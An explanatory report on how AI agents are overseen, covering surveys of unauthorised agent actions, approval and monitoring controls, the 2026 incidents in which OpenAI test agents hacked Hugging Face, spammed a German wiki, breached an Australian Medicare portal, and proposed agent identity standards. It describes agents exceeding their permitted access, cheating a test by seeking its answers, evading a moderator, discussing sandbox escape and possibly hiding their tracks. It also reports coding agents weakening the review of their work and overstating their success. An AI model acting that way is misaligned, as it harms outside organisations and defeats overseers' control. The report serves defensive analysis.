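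Mascellino gives no precise definition of "out of scope", so an agent that opened one extra folder may count alongside one that deleted a database. The breakdown gives some idea of severity. About 29% of respondents reported a measurable impact on their organisation, and 35.6% had caught a near-miss before it caused material harm. These add up to almost exactly 65%, so more than half of the affected companies may have had only near-misses.

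*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a larger and more specific survey, of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. It found that three-quarters of organisations had at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter had an agent that connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares had one that reached data it should not have seen or started an action nobody had approved. The article's commentary comes from an executive at Illumio, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for restricting connections between systems.

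A survey by the security company Salt Security found a lower figure, with 49.8% of security and technology professionals having confirmed or suspected an unauthorised agent action within a year (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). Salt sells products that address the problem.

Surveys of companies reveal little about how often a given agent misbehaves, because a company with more agents has more chances to see a failure. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, used an AI model to judge 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In 1.9% of sessions from a public collection, the agent seriously weakened the monitoring or review of its work without permission, and in 1.8% it seriously overstated its success. The rates in Transluce's own sessions were 0.0% and 0.1%. Behaviour counted as serious if it was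 blatant or had significant consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight into live use.

If one kind of serious misbehaviour occurs independently in 2% of sessions, a company that runs 52 sessions has a 65% chance of at least one case. A busy team of programmers could run that many in a day. EMA's figure is therefore compatible with agents that behave well nearly all the time, and many of the companies reporting no incidents may not have noticed theirs. The gap between Transluce's two collections suggests that the rate depends heavily on who uses the agents and for what, although Zhang's data cannot show which differences matter.

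### How people respond to requests for approval

Companies are requiring less human approval even as these incidents occur. In the survey Zorz describes, 70% of respondents said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have required a person's approval a year earlier. That figure may include companies that stopped checking only minor actions, such as calendar changes. But only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, so many companies cannot reliably make up for less approval beforehand by checking everything afterwards.

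Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks for permission before it edits a file or runs most commands. In *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. Most requests from a good agent deserve approval, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. A better test would mix harmful requests in with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones users approve.

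Users also ask to see fewer requests as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users let Claude Code work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, this rose to more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between two messages from the user.)

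Experienced users therefore seem to approve fewer individual steps and rely more on watching the agent and intervening when it goes wrong. Part of the change may be due to selection, since people who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it 750 times. Watching works well when a programmer can see the agent heading in a poor direction over 20 minutes, but badly for an action that takes a second, such as submitting a form or deleting a table.

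People may pay even less attention to better agents, because an agent that makes a mistake every month doesn't keep its user alert the way one that makes a mistake every hour does. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists a natural incentive for less oversight among the reasons a more capable model can pose greater risks. It adds that such models choose more complex methods, which people find harder to supervise casually.

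An approval request may not give even an attentive person enough information to decide. Suppose the coding assistant for the tennis club's site asks the treasurer whether it may "apply database changes". She cannot tell whether this would add a column for members' birthdays or delete the members' records. The warning "this will delete 214 members' records" would help her much more. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should calculate that number, because the agent's description may be wrong, as Lemkin found.

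### How many reviewers it would take

IDC forecasts that agents will take 217 billion actions a day in 2029, which is too many for people to check. At ten seconds per check, reviewing them all would take about 75 million people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. That is more than the population of the United Kingdom. Checking just 1% of the actions would still take about 750,000 people.

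Ten seconds may be enough to compare a £40 refund with an order, but not to read a page of code. At one minute per check, the full review would need about 450 million people. These totals exaggerate the work a sensible company would attempt, because many actions, such as looking up a delivery date or opening a calendar, need no check.

A random 1% sample of an agent's actions would miss any particular harmful action, such as a single deletion, 99 times out of 100. Sampling is more useful for finding repeated mistakes. If a refund agent misreads dates 300 times, there is about a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one of those errors.

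The work would also be dull. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each action gets through 2,880 in an eight-hour day. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the reviewer sees a harmful one about every three and a half working days. Reviewers would find it hard not to click "approve" out of habit, and a company that measured them by speed would encourage this.

### What other controls catch and miss

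Five alternatives need much less human attention, but none would have handled all three cases well.

| Control | Replit's deleted database | False murder tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only for irreversible acts | Could have stopped it if the rule covered deletion | Could have stopped it if the rule covered web forms | Could have stopped them if the rule covered web forms |
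| Automatic monitoring | Might have blocked the command | Might have spotted the invented claim | Might have spotted the broken instruction |
| Undo and backups | Restored the data | Would not have helped once an officer acted on the tip | The department could discard the forms |
| Spending limits | No help | No help | A similar cap on forms might have reduced the total |
| Stop switch | Too late for a single command | Too late for a single form | Could have prevented 19 of the 20 if somebody had noticed the first |

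**Requiring approval only for irreversible actions** makes the workload manageable. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions it examined from customers using its models through their own software were irreversible. At a company with 15,000 agents and about 3 million actions a day, which is IDC's average for 2029, checking every action would need more than 1,000 people, while checking 0.8% would need about eight. A larger share of the requests reviewers saw would also deserve thought, which should help them stay alert.

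It is hard to decide which acts should require human approval. Lemkin's data was recoverable, so a rule that covered only irreversible acts might have let the agent delete it. Sending a web form can have serious consequences even though it looks trivial, for example when the form goes to a murder investigation. It is safer to require approval for whole kinds of action, such as deleting records, paying money or sending anything outside the company, even if this adds some unnecessary requests.

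**Automatic monitoring** can check every action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious. It blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the action first matters because a log would have recorded the false tip only after the police website had received it.

In *Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The sample is small, so the true miss rate could be quite different. If a company's agents took 3 million actions a day, of which one in 10,000 was harmful, a classifier with these error rates would catch about 250 harmful actions a day and block about 12,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its blocks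 would be justified. The company could tell the agent to try a safer method after each block and call a person only if the blocks continue. This avoids most of the interruptions but gives a persistent agent another chance to get a harmful action past the classifier.

Slower monitoring is still useful because it can examine a whole job instead of one step. Anthropic found several intrusions into outside companies by reviewing 141,006 test runs afterwards, and the two victims it reached had not noticed the intrusions (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

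**Undo and backups** work even when nobody understands why the agent failed. They suit databases, documents and code, where a company can keep earlier versions cheaply. A nightly backup can still lose up to a day's work, and backups don't help if the agent's credentials let it delete them. The company should keep them under an account that no agent can use, and practise restoring them. Lemkin did not find out that his restore function worked until he needed it.

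Outside the company's own systems, undoing an action usually requires someone else's cooperation. The kettle shop can ask a customer to return a mistaken refund, but the customer may refuse. Nobody can take back a secret once a stranger has read it. The Australian assistant that removed a customer from a gym's waiting list could not put the person back, although the gym's staff might have been able to.

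**Spending limits** cap losses without anyone having to judge whether an action is right. They need to cover the total as well as each payment, since an agent with a £50 limit per refund can still lose £5,000 through 100 refunds. A limit on the number of actions works the same way and would have ended the nine-day conversation between two OpenClaw agents much sooner. Such limits don't stop harmful actions that cost the agent's owner nothing, such as sending the false tip. A low limit also interrupts legitimate work. If a faulty batch of kettles brings in 300 complaints, the shop will want its agent to pay more refunds than usual.

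**Stop switches** are useful once somebody knows that an agent is misbehaving. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks the jobs its research models are running. The system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also stops the models if the system itself fails. This is a sensible design, because otherwise agents would keep running when they were least supervised.

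The 35 seconds start at the decision, so they do not include the time it takes to notice a problem. In the company with 15,000 agents, they would together take about 1,200 actions during those 35 seconds. Halting a model's output also may not stop a program the agent has already started, such as a script deleting old files one by one. An operator may have to stop that program separately and cancel the agent's credentials.

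Most companies seem much slower than OpenAI at stopping an agent. In the survey for Cequence, only 32.2% of companies had automatic tools that could catch and halt a straying agent within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work, Mascellino reports. Salt Security found that only 17.5% of organisations could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly in live use. Most of the others, Cross writes, have to take the whole affected application offline by hand. A company that has to close its online shop to stop one refund agent may hesitate, and the agent keeps paying refunds while the company decides.

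## Agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing entered or disrupted the systems of organisations not involved in the work. They broke into Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models and data), flooded a German programming wiki with messages and obtained non-public files from an Australian government portal. Nobody had told them to do this, and in each case they bypassed limits OpenAI had set. Hugging Face learned whose agents they were within about nine days, but others did not find out for around three months.

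### Hugging Face, July

Over the weekend of 11 and 12 July, an intruder broke into Hugging Face's dataset-processing servers and spread to several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had caught the intrusion earlier that week. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing credentials and informed law enforcement. It concluded from more than 17,000 recorded actions that a system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know who ran them.

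Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, on its own computers.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. They looked for the answers instead of solving the test as intended, and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also reached credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

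OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking its systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July OpenAI told Hugging Face. The two companies compared evidence and found that both had records of the same stolen credentials. OpenAI says the activity that set off the alarm played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so it might have taken longer to make the connection if its agents had not also attacked its own systems.

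Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents in a test and allowed the test to continue. A month earlier, another team had seen agents reach the internet when they were not supposed to.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 28 July that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It promised to keep notifying the services' owners.

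### DseWiki, from May

On 24 May, agents began posting on DseWiki, a small, almost dormant German wiki for programmers. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises what four independent researchers found. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. Two weeks later, the activity surged to about 13,000 edits in a week. When the agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages, they created backup copies. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst at the start of July.

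The agents were apparently working on web research tasks with a time limit, and they left each other answers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that some posts also discussed ways to attack the wiki and impersonate its moderators. The main harms were the moderator's lost time and the damage to the wiki's contents. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* found the site unavailable in September, possibly because of the publicity.

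The researchers and Reuters made the case public on 4 September. Reuters' sources said OpenAI had known about it for weeks, and SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI employees visited the wiki after the agents stopped. Some of Reuters' sources also said that legal advisers and others at OpenAI had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation, but this does not explain why the public, and apparently the wiki, had to learn about the incident from outsiders.

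Fortune (2026) soon reported that agents had reached at least 12 more websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers kept finding others. Reuters judged that the agents' use of these further sites did not amount to hacking (*Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026) writes in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* that the foundation discovered this itself, and stresses that the attack on the tool failed.

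### Government websites in Australia and the United States

The Australian case was more serious because an agent obtained files that were not public. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) gives the date and the task. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) calls the breach possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that the agents did not open individuals' medical records.

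Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September and said officials had not heard about it until almost three months after it happened. OpenAI apologised six days later and admitted it should have told the government about the breach promptly after discovering it. Officials may have added to the delay, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra.

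Cable, Chiu and colleagues found that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Education Department website on 17 June (*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, published by Transluce, 2026). The requests match a question from a public test of web research, about which of four states had the most school counsellors for each reported victim of racial harassment. The answer requires only eight numbers, two for each state. The traffic included one crude hacking attempt, which failed. Transluce told the department on 25 September, and a spokesperson said the department had observed no impact on its services.

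That same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no access to non-public SEC information and no evidence of a compromise at the agency. The title of Moon's *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (2026) therefore seems too strong. Cable and colleagues also found no case in their American and Canadian data of agents obtaining non-public information.

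OpenAI also played down a report by the security firm Asymmetric Security, which found that agents had collected data from 55 websites, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI agents obscured hacking activity targeting government websites* (2026). Asymmetric found that the agents had concealed some of their activity but could not determine whether they did so deliberately. OpenAI replied that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research using public web content, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because nearly all of the 200,000 requests for school statistics would look harmless one at a time, and the Medicare breach also began as routine research.

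### How long the victims waited

| | Hugging Face | DseWiki | Medicare portal | US Education Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents active | 11–13 July | 24 May–2 July | 18 June | 17 June |
| Victim noticed | Week of 13 July | 2 June | No public sign that it noticed before OpenAI told it | No public sign that it noticed before 25 September |
| Learned whose agents they were | 20 July | 4 September at the latest | September | 25 September at the latest |
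| Who told it | OpenAI | Apparently researchers and the press | OpenAI | Transluce |
| Delay from first activity | 9 days | Up to 103 days | Almost 3 months | Up to 100 days |

Hugging Face probably learned so quickly because it had announced the intrusion and had evidence to compare with OpenAI's. An organisation that does not notice an intrusion can neither announce it nor compare evidence. The Medicare portal's operators therefore depended on OpenAI to examine its own records and notify them.

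The delays also gave the agents time to affect other organisations. If somebody had traced the DseWiki posts to OpenAI on 2 June, the company would have had 15 days to stop its web research agents before the requests to the Education Department, and 16 days before the Medicare breach. It might still not have acted, given how it handled the warning on 27 June.

### Working out whose agents they were

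In the DseWiki posts, many of the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. An impostor could have written the same thing, but OpenAI later confirmed that the posts came from its agents.

Transluce then searched the public records of a service that scans web pages for security threats, using the wiki as a reference point (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*). The researchers found failed attempts to hack the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency, and Data USA, a public data service. The targets, methods and timing matched those of the DseWiki agents, so they attributed both attempts to the same group. They could not directly link a third attempt, on the University of New Mexico's digital library, to that group, and they do not confidently attribute similar traffic at Canada's national archive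 to OpenAI.

More than 10,000 of the requests to the Education Department carried a tag beginning with "oai", which looks like an abbreviation of OpenAI. Nearly all of the tagged requests concerned the question about school counsellors. The tag is useful evidence of a link to OpenAI but not conclusive, because anyone can add such a tag to a web request.

The scanning records include similar activity as late as 16 September, almost two months after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. Nolan (2026) reports in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange that month. If these agents were OpenAI's, the company had still not contained the problem.

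### Thousands of agents with no single account to block

The DseWiki agents posted about 18,000 messages under 3,700 names they had given themselves, or about five per name. Blocking one name after its first post would have prevented only about four more messages, whereas a website can usually stop a nuisance by blocking one account. The exact number of agents is unknown, because one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

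Deleting the posts by hand was also too slow to work. At ten seconds each, undoing the 13,000 edits made in the busiest week would take about 36 hours, and agents were making copies in the meantime. Ordinary spam programs can also post faster than a moderator can delete, but unlike most of them, these agents read the moderator's actions and warned each other.

Sharing also makes each discovery more useful. On 10 July, one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users on the internet and posted them on an internal message board that the agents had improvised, where other agents could use them. Other agents later repeated a successful attack that they had not invented. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also describes the attack as coordinated on a shared message board. It investigated with Redwood Research and took no payment from OpenAI.

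If 1,000 agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way into a system, one will succeed on average. If that agent shares its method with the others, all of them can get in. The system's owner may then see many small intrusions from different addresses, with nothing to show that they are connected.

### What a site owner can do now

*Rate limits* cap the number of requests or edits one visitor can make in a given time. They work well against a single busy program but poorly against 3,700 names that post five times each. A limit for the whole site is harder to avoid. DseWiki could have held new edits for approval once the day's total passed, say, 50, which would rarely have affected its few human users.

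Blocking works best when a site's owner knows where legitimate visitors come from. Hobby programmers seldom edit a wiki from a data centre, so DseWiki could have refused edits from large cloud services without turning away many real contributors. The Education Department has a harder choice, because researchers have good reasons to download school statistics with programs that run on those same services. Some of the agents' requests also reached government sites through unrelated web services. The sites' owners would have seen those services' addresses and might have blocked innocent organisations.

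A site owner who does not know who the operator is can still reach them through an abuse report. Public registers show which company controls an internet address, and if it is a cloud company, it can usually work out which customer was using the address. The site owner sends the company the times, addresses and examples of the requests, and the company can warn the customer or suspend the account. This takes patience, and a large company may treat a complaint from a tiny wiki as routine spam.

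These measures would not have protected Hugging Face, where the agents exploited flaws and used other people's credentials. It needed faster detection, and has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a member of staff within minutes, any day of the week. Its trouble with commercial models also suggests that a company should choose a model for investigating attacks before it needs one.

### What is still missing

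Site owners have no reliable label that identifies an agent's operator. With such a label, the moderator could have blocked all the posts at once, or slowed them down, without affecting the wiki's human users. The label would have to be hard to forge, which is one aim of the proposed standards for agent identity. The operator's network would also have to add it, rather than the agent, because an agent that ignores other instructions may leave it out.

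A good system for labelling agents' traffic would have helped the wikis more than Hugging Face. Fortune reports that the agents on the wikis had permission to use the web, so OpenAI could have labelled their traffic as it left. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not supposed to have internet access, and their traffic would probably have bypassed any labelling system.

A label is of limited use unless it includes a contact for people who can match a complaint to a particular test and halt it. OpenAI's own staff did not see the importance of the June alert, so a complaint sent to a general customer service address might have achieved nothing.

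The third gap is the lack of a clear duty to notify the people affected. Data protection laws often require an organisation to report a breach of its own systems, but the Medicare portal's operators could not report a breach they did not know about. A duty on the company running the agents would fill this gap, but it would also have to require the company to check what its agents had done. Otherwise, a company that never checked would have nothing to report. The duty would also need a threshold, because an agent that loads a public page too often is less urgent than one that opens private files.

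### Investigations in Australia, the EU and the United States

Australia has taken the most public action. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) reports that a government task force is investigating, and Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026) reports that Albanese ordered a forensic examination. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in early October and described new safety measures. OpenAI conceded that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Neither the task force nor the committee appears to have announced any penalty.

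It is less clear whether the EU has opened a formal case. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, an AI-written summary, says that the EU is investigating. Fortune (2026) mentions that OpenAI had given answers to the EU by early September, but an authority can ask questions without opening a formal case.

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August while investigating the Hugging Face breach, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. No charges or settlements seem to have followed. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved that disclosure rules should be mandatory. At the start of October, the United States had no federal law specifically governing such AI models, only a voluntary code that technology executives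 had adopted in September.

Laws written for human hackers often depend on what a person intended, so investigators may find it hard to apply them to these events. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A negligence claim would raise different questions, such as whether OpenAI should have stopped the test after the June alert.

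### From a laboratory to an ordinary workplace

OpenAI argues that the Hugging Face attack arose from conditions its customers do not face. The test required hacking, the usual safeguards were off, and the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype trained to be highly persistent. Some tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold.

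That is a large reduction, though OpenAI has an interest in reporting it. Its value also depends on how often agents face such situations. As a hypothetical example, if an unprotected agent attacked an outside system in 1% of its hardest jobs, a 100-fold reduction would leave one attack in every 10,000 such jobs. A company with 15,000 agents that each did one such job a day would still cause about ten attacks a week.

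The government cases are a better guide to office work because those agents were looking up statistics, and businesses give agents similar jobs every day. The kettle shop might ask an agent to check a competitor's prices, and if the competitor's website blocked it, a persistent agent might look for another way in. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that models hacked real systems during tests, so the behaviour is not limited to one company.

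Still, the Australian and American agents were being tested or trained, and there is no public count of how often finished products break into other systems. An ordinary company would also run far fewer agents, usually with no shared place to exchange discoveries. These differences make a coordinated attack on the scale of the Hugging Face one unlikely to start at such a company. A single agent trying to break into one website is much more plausible, and most companies have fewer people than OpenAI to notice it.

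The shop can reduce the risk by restricting its price-checking agent to approved websites, with a low limit on requests to each. It should enforce the restriction and the limit outside the model, and record every request so that it can answer a competitor's complaint. It should also accept "I could not find the price" as a satisfactory result. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some of its models for reaching a goal by unauthorised means, which can teach a model to do it again.

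## Proposed identity and permission standards for agents

The US standards agency NIST is working out how companies should identify AI agents and limit what they may do. By early December 2026 it had issued no standard for this, and its advice was voluntary. Companies can already follow much of that advice for agents that stay inside their own systems. Controlling an agent that passes authority to other agents is much harder. So is recognising a stranger's agent on the open web, which DseWiki's moderator needed to do.

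### What NIST has published

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) says the initiative is meant to produce interoperability standards, which let agents and services from different suppliers work together. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published the same month, proposes a project to show how companies can use products already on the market to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would produce a practical guide with worked examples. It would begin with agents inside businesses and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not have helped DseWiki.

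The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a programme note for a talk in November. NIST has published a summary of them, but its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and gives no closing date. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now writes instead of "AI".)

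Two blog posts followed. NIST's *Back to the Future*, from August, warns that companies are repeating old mistakes with agents, such as sharing passwords and issuing keys that last for years. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) came out in October. In September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), they recommend how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, check and revoke tokens. The guidelines are relevant to thefts like the Drift breach, whether or not the stolen token belongs to an agent.

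None of this requires private companies to give their agents identities. Even *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued after the year's incidents, is voluntary. Otsuka and colleagues found no federal law on AI identity in the United States. The EU and China have binding rules on labelling AI-generated content, but those labels don't show whose agent took an action, such as placing an order. Singapore's guidance comes closest, with a registry of trusted agents, short-lived tokens and a ban on passing privileges between agents without explicit authorization.

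Doug Cossa, an intelligence official, said in August that the US government also had no unified system for identifying its own AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Voluntary guidelines can become binding in practice if large customers or insurers write them into contracts.

### Why a human login does not suit an agent

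An agent has no fingerprint to check, and anyone who can copy its files can usually copy its password or key too.

Suppose the kettle shop runs 50 copies of its refund agent during a sale, all with the same key. The key doesn't identify which copy issued a strange refund, and cancelling it stops all 50. A thief who uses the key looks like another copy of the agent. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities.

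Agents also run for very different lengths of time. One may finish in two minutes, while another monitors a mailbox for a year. A key that expires after 90 days lasts far too long for the first agent and will interrupt the second. Many login systems also rely on a person at a screen to give consent, but an agent may need access when nobody is there.

The model behind an agent can change while its name and keys stay the same. If the shop switches to a cheaper model, the payment service will still accept the agent, even though the agent may now handle complaints differently. One proposed design puts a digital fingerprint of the model and its software into the agent's identity, so that any change invalidates it. This would catch the switch, but the shop would need a new credential after every small update. It also couldn't calculate the fingerprint itself if it rented the model from another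 company.

Agents that create other agents cause a further problem, because the new ones may be unregistered. An outside service could receive a request from a newly created agent that will exist for only a couple of minutes.

It is therefore unclear whether an agent's identity should refer to the model, the shop's set-up of it, or one of the 50 running copies. In November, engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, debated the difference between software and a running instance of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, argues that a service rarely needs to know every detail of an agent's identity. The payment service mainly needs to know that the agent is allowed to issue a £40 refund, while an investigator may need to find the exact copy that issued it.

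### Tokens that name both the agent and its principal

OAuth, the common standard for granting apps access, can already carry some of this information. The OpenID Foundation proposes an *on-behalf-of* token. It would work as follows when a manager uses an agent to order office supplies.

1. The manager logs in and receives a token that names her.
2. The agent sends this token to the company's authorization server, together with a credential of its own.
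3. The server checks both and issues a new token. One field names the manager and another names the agent.
4. The ordering system reads both names, checks what the token allows and records who acted for whom.

This avoids the impersonation that results when an agent uses a person's password. Other extensions to OAuth allow a token to authorize, for example, a payment of up to $50 instead of payments in general, and allow it to be bound to a private key that the agent keeps.

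If the manager is away, the server can send an approval request to her phone. NIST also mentions having her approve a "flight plan" for the whole job, to reduce the number of requests. She still has to understand the plan, and the agent may need to do something outside it halfway through the job.

These protections can fail once an agent has logged in. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which relies on OAuth. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent logged in to an MCP server may be able to use every tool there without a separate check for each. If the server offers both "look up an order" and "delete an order", permission to connect may be enough to use either. The call that deletes an order also contains no proof that anyone approved it.

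### Agent Cards and decentralised identifiers

Tokens work best when the agent and the service already have some connection. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) helps agents from different companies find each other. Each agent publishes an *Agent Card* at a standard web address. This small file lists the agent's name, its skills and how to log in to it. The kettle shop's agent could read a courier's card, see that the courier's agent arranges collections, and ask it to arrange one for a cracked kettle.

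The courier can sign its card, which proves that nobody has altered it and links it to the courier's key. But the card contains only what its owner chose to write, so a fraudster can publish a properly signed card for a courier that doesn't exist.

*Decentralised identifiers* are meant to let an agent use proof issued by one organisation when dealing with another. The agent signs with a private key to show that it controls an identifier, without using a central login company. Its employer can also give it a signed credential stating, for example, that it may order up to $500 of supplies. A shop can check the employer's signature without opening an account for the agent. The agent could use a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show that its limit is high enough while keeping the limit private.

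Anyone can create such an identifier, so it proves little until someone trustworthy issues a credential for it. The shop still has to decide which employers, banks or registries to trust. Several groups are adapting the technology to agents, but much of this work is at an early stage. For example, did:trail, an identifier format for agents, was still a draft in April 2026.

### Identifiers for running programs

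The most mature designs identify a particular running program. SPIFFE, a system that companies already use for ordinary software, issues each program a short-lived digital certificate. It first checks details such as which machine the program is on, which user account started it and which software package it came from, so another program on the same machine can't obtain the certificate just by requesting it. Each of the kettle shop's 50 agents could therefore have its own certificate, and the shop could cancel one without stopping the others.

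An IETF draft would add a fresh signature to each request, so that the agent can still be identified after the request passes through several systems. An attacker who copied one signed request could not turn it into a different one. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block already uses SPIFFE, the IETF's related work and OAuth together in live systems. This is better evidence than a laboratory test, but Block has much more technical staff than a small shop.

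### Signed payment mandates

A payment mandate is a signed record of what a buyer has authorised an agent to buy. Google announced one such design, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. The buyer can sign for a particular basket at a particular price, or set conditions in advance, such as running shoes for under $100. The shop and the payment company can check the signature and keep the mandate as evidence in case the buyer disputes the purchase.

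A mandate for a particular basket leaves the agent little room for error, but the buyer has to be available to sign it. Conditions set in advance leave more room for error, because a misleading web page could steer the agent towards a poor-quality pair of shoes for $99 that still matches the mandate.

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for replacing passwords, is looking at ways to tie an agent's credential to its user, though NIST says this work is in its early phases. *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) reports that FIDO and others are also building systems for human approval.

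### Passing $10,000 of authority down a chain

Suppose a manager is allowed to spend up to $10,000 of her company's money. She asks her agent to equip a small meeting room and gives it $500. The agent starts a helper to buy a lamp and gives it $50, which it can spend at only one shop and within one hour.

| Holder | Spending limit | Where | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | $10,000 | Any supplier | She leaves the job |
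| Agent | $500 | Approved office suppliers | One week from now |
| Helper | $50 | One lamp shop | One hour from now |

A chain of signatures can enforce these limits. The company signs a statement that gives the manager her $10,000 limit and names her public key, which others use to check her signature. She signs one that gives the agent a $500 limit, and the agent signs one that gives the helper a $50 limit. When the helper buys the lamp, it signs the order and sends all three statements with it. The company's payment service checks every signature and applies every limit.

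If the helper changes its limit to $80, the agent's signature no longer matches and the service refuses the order. If the agent signs a statement letting the helper spend $600, the helper still can't spend more than $500, because the manager's limit on the agent also applies. The helper could let another agent spend $20 at the same shop, but couldn't let it buy from a different one. Engineers call this narrowing of permissions *attenuation*.

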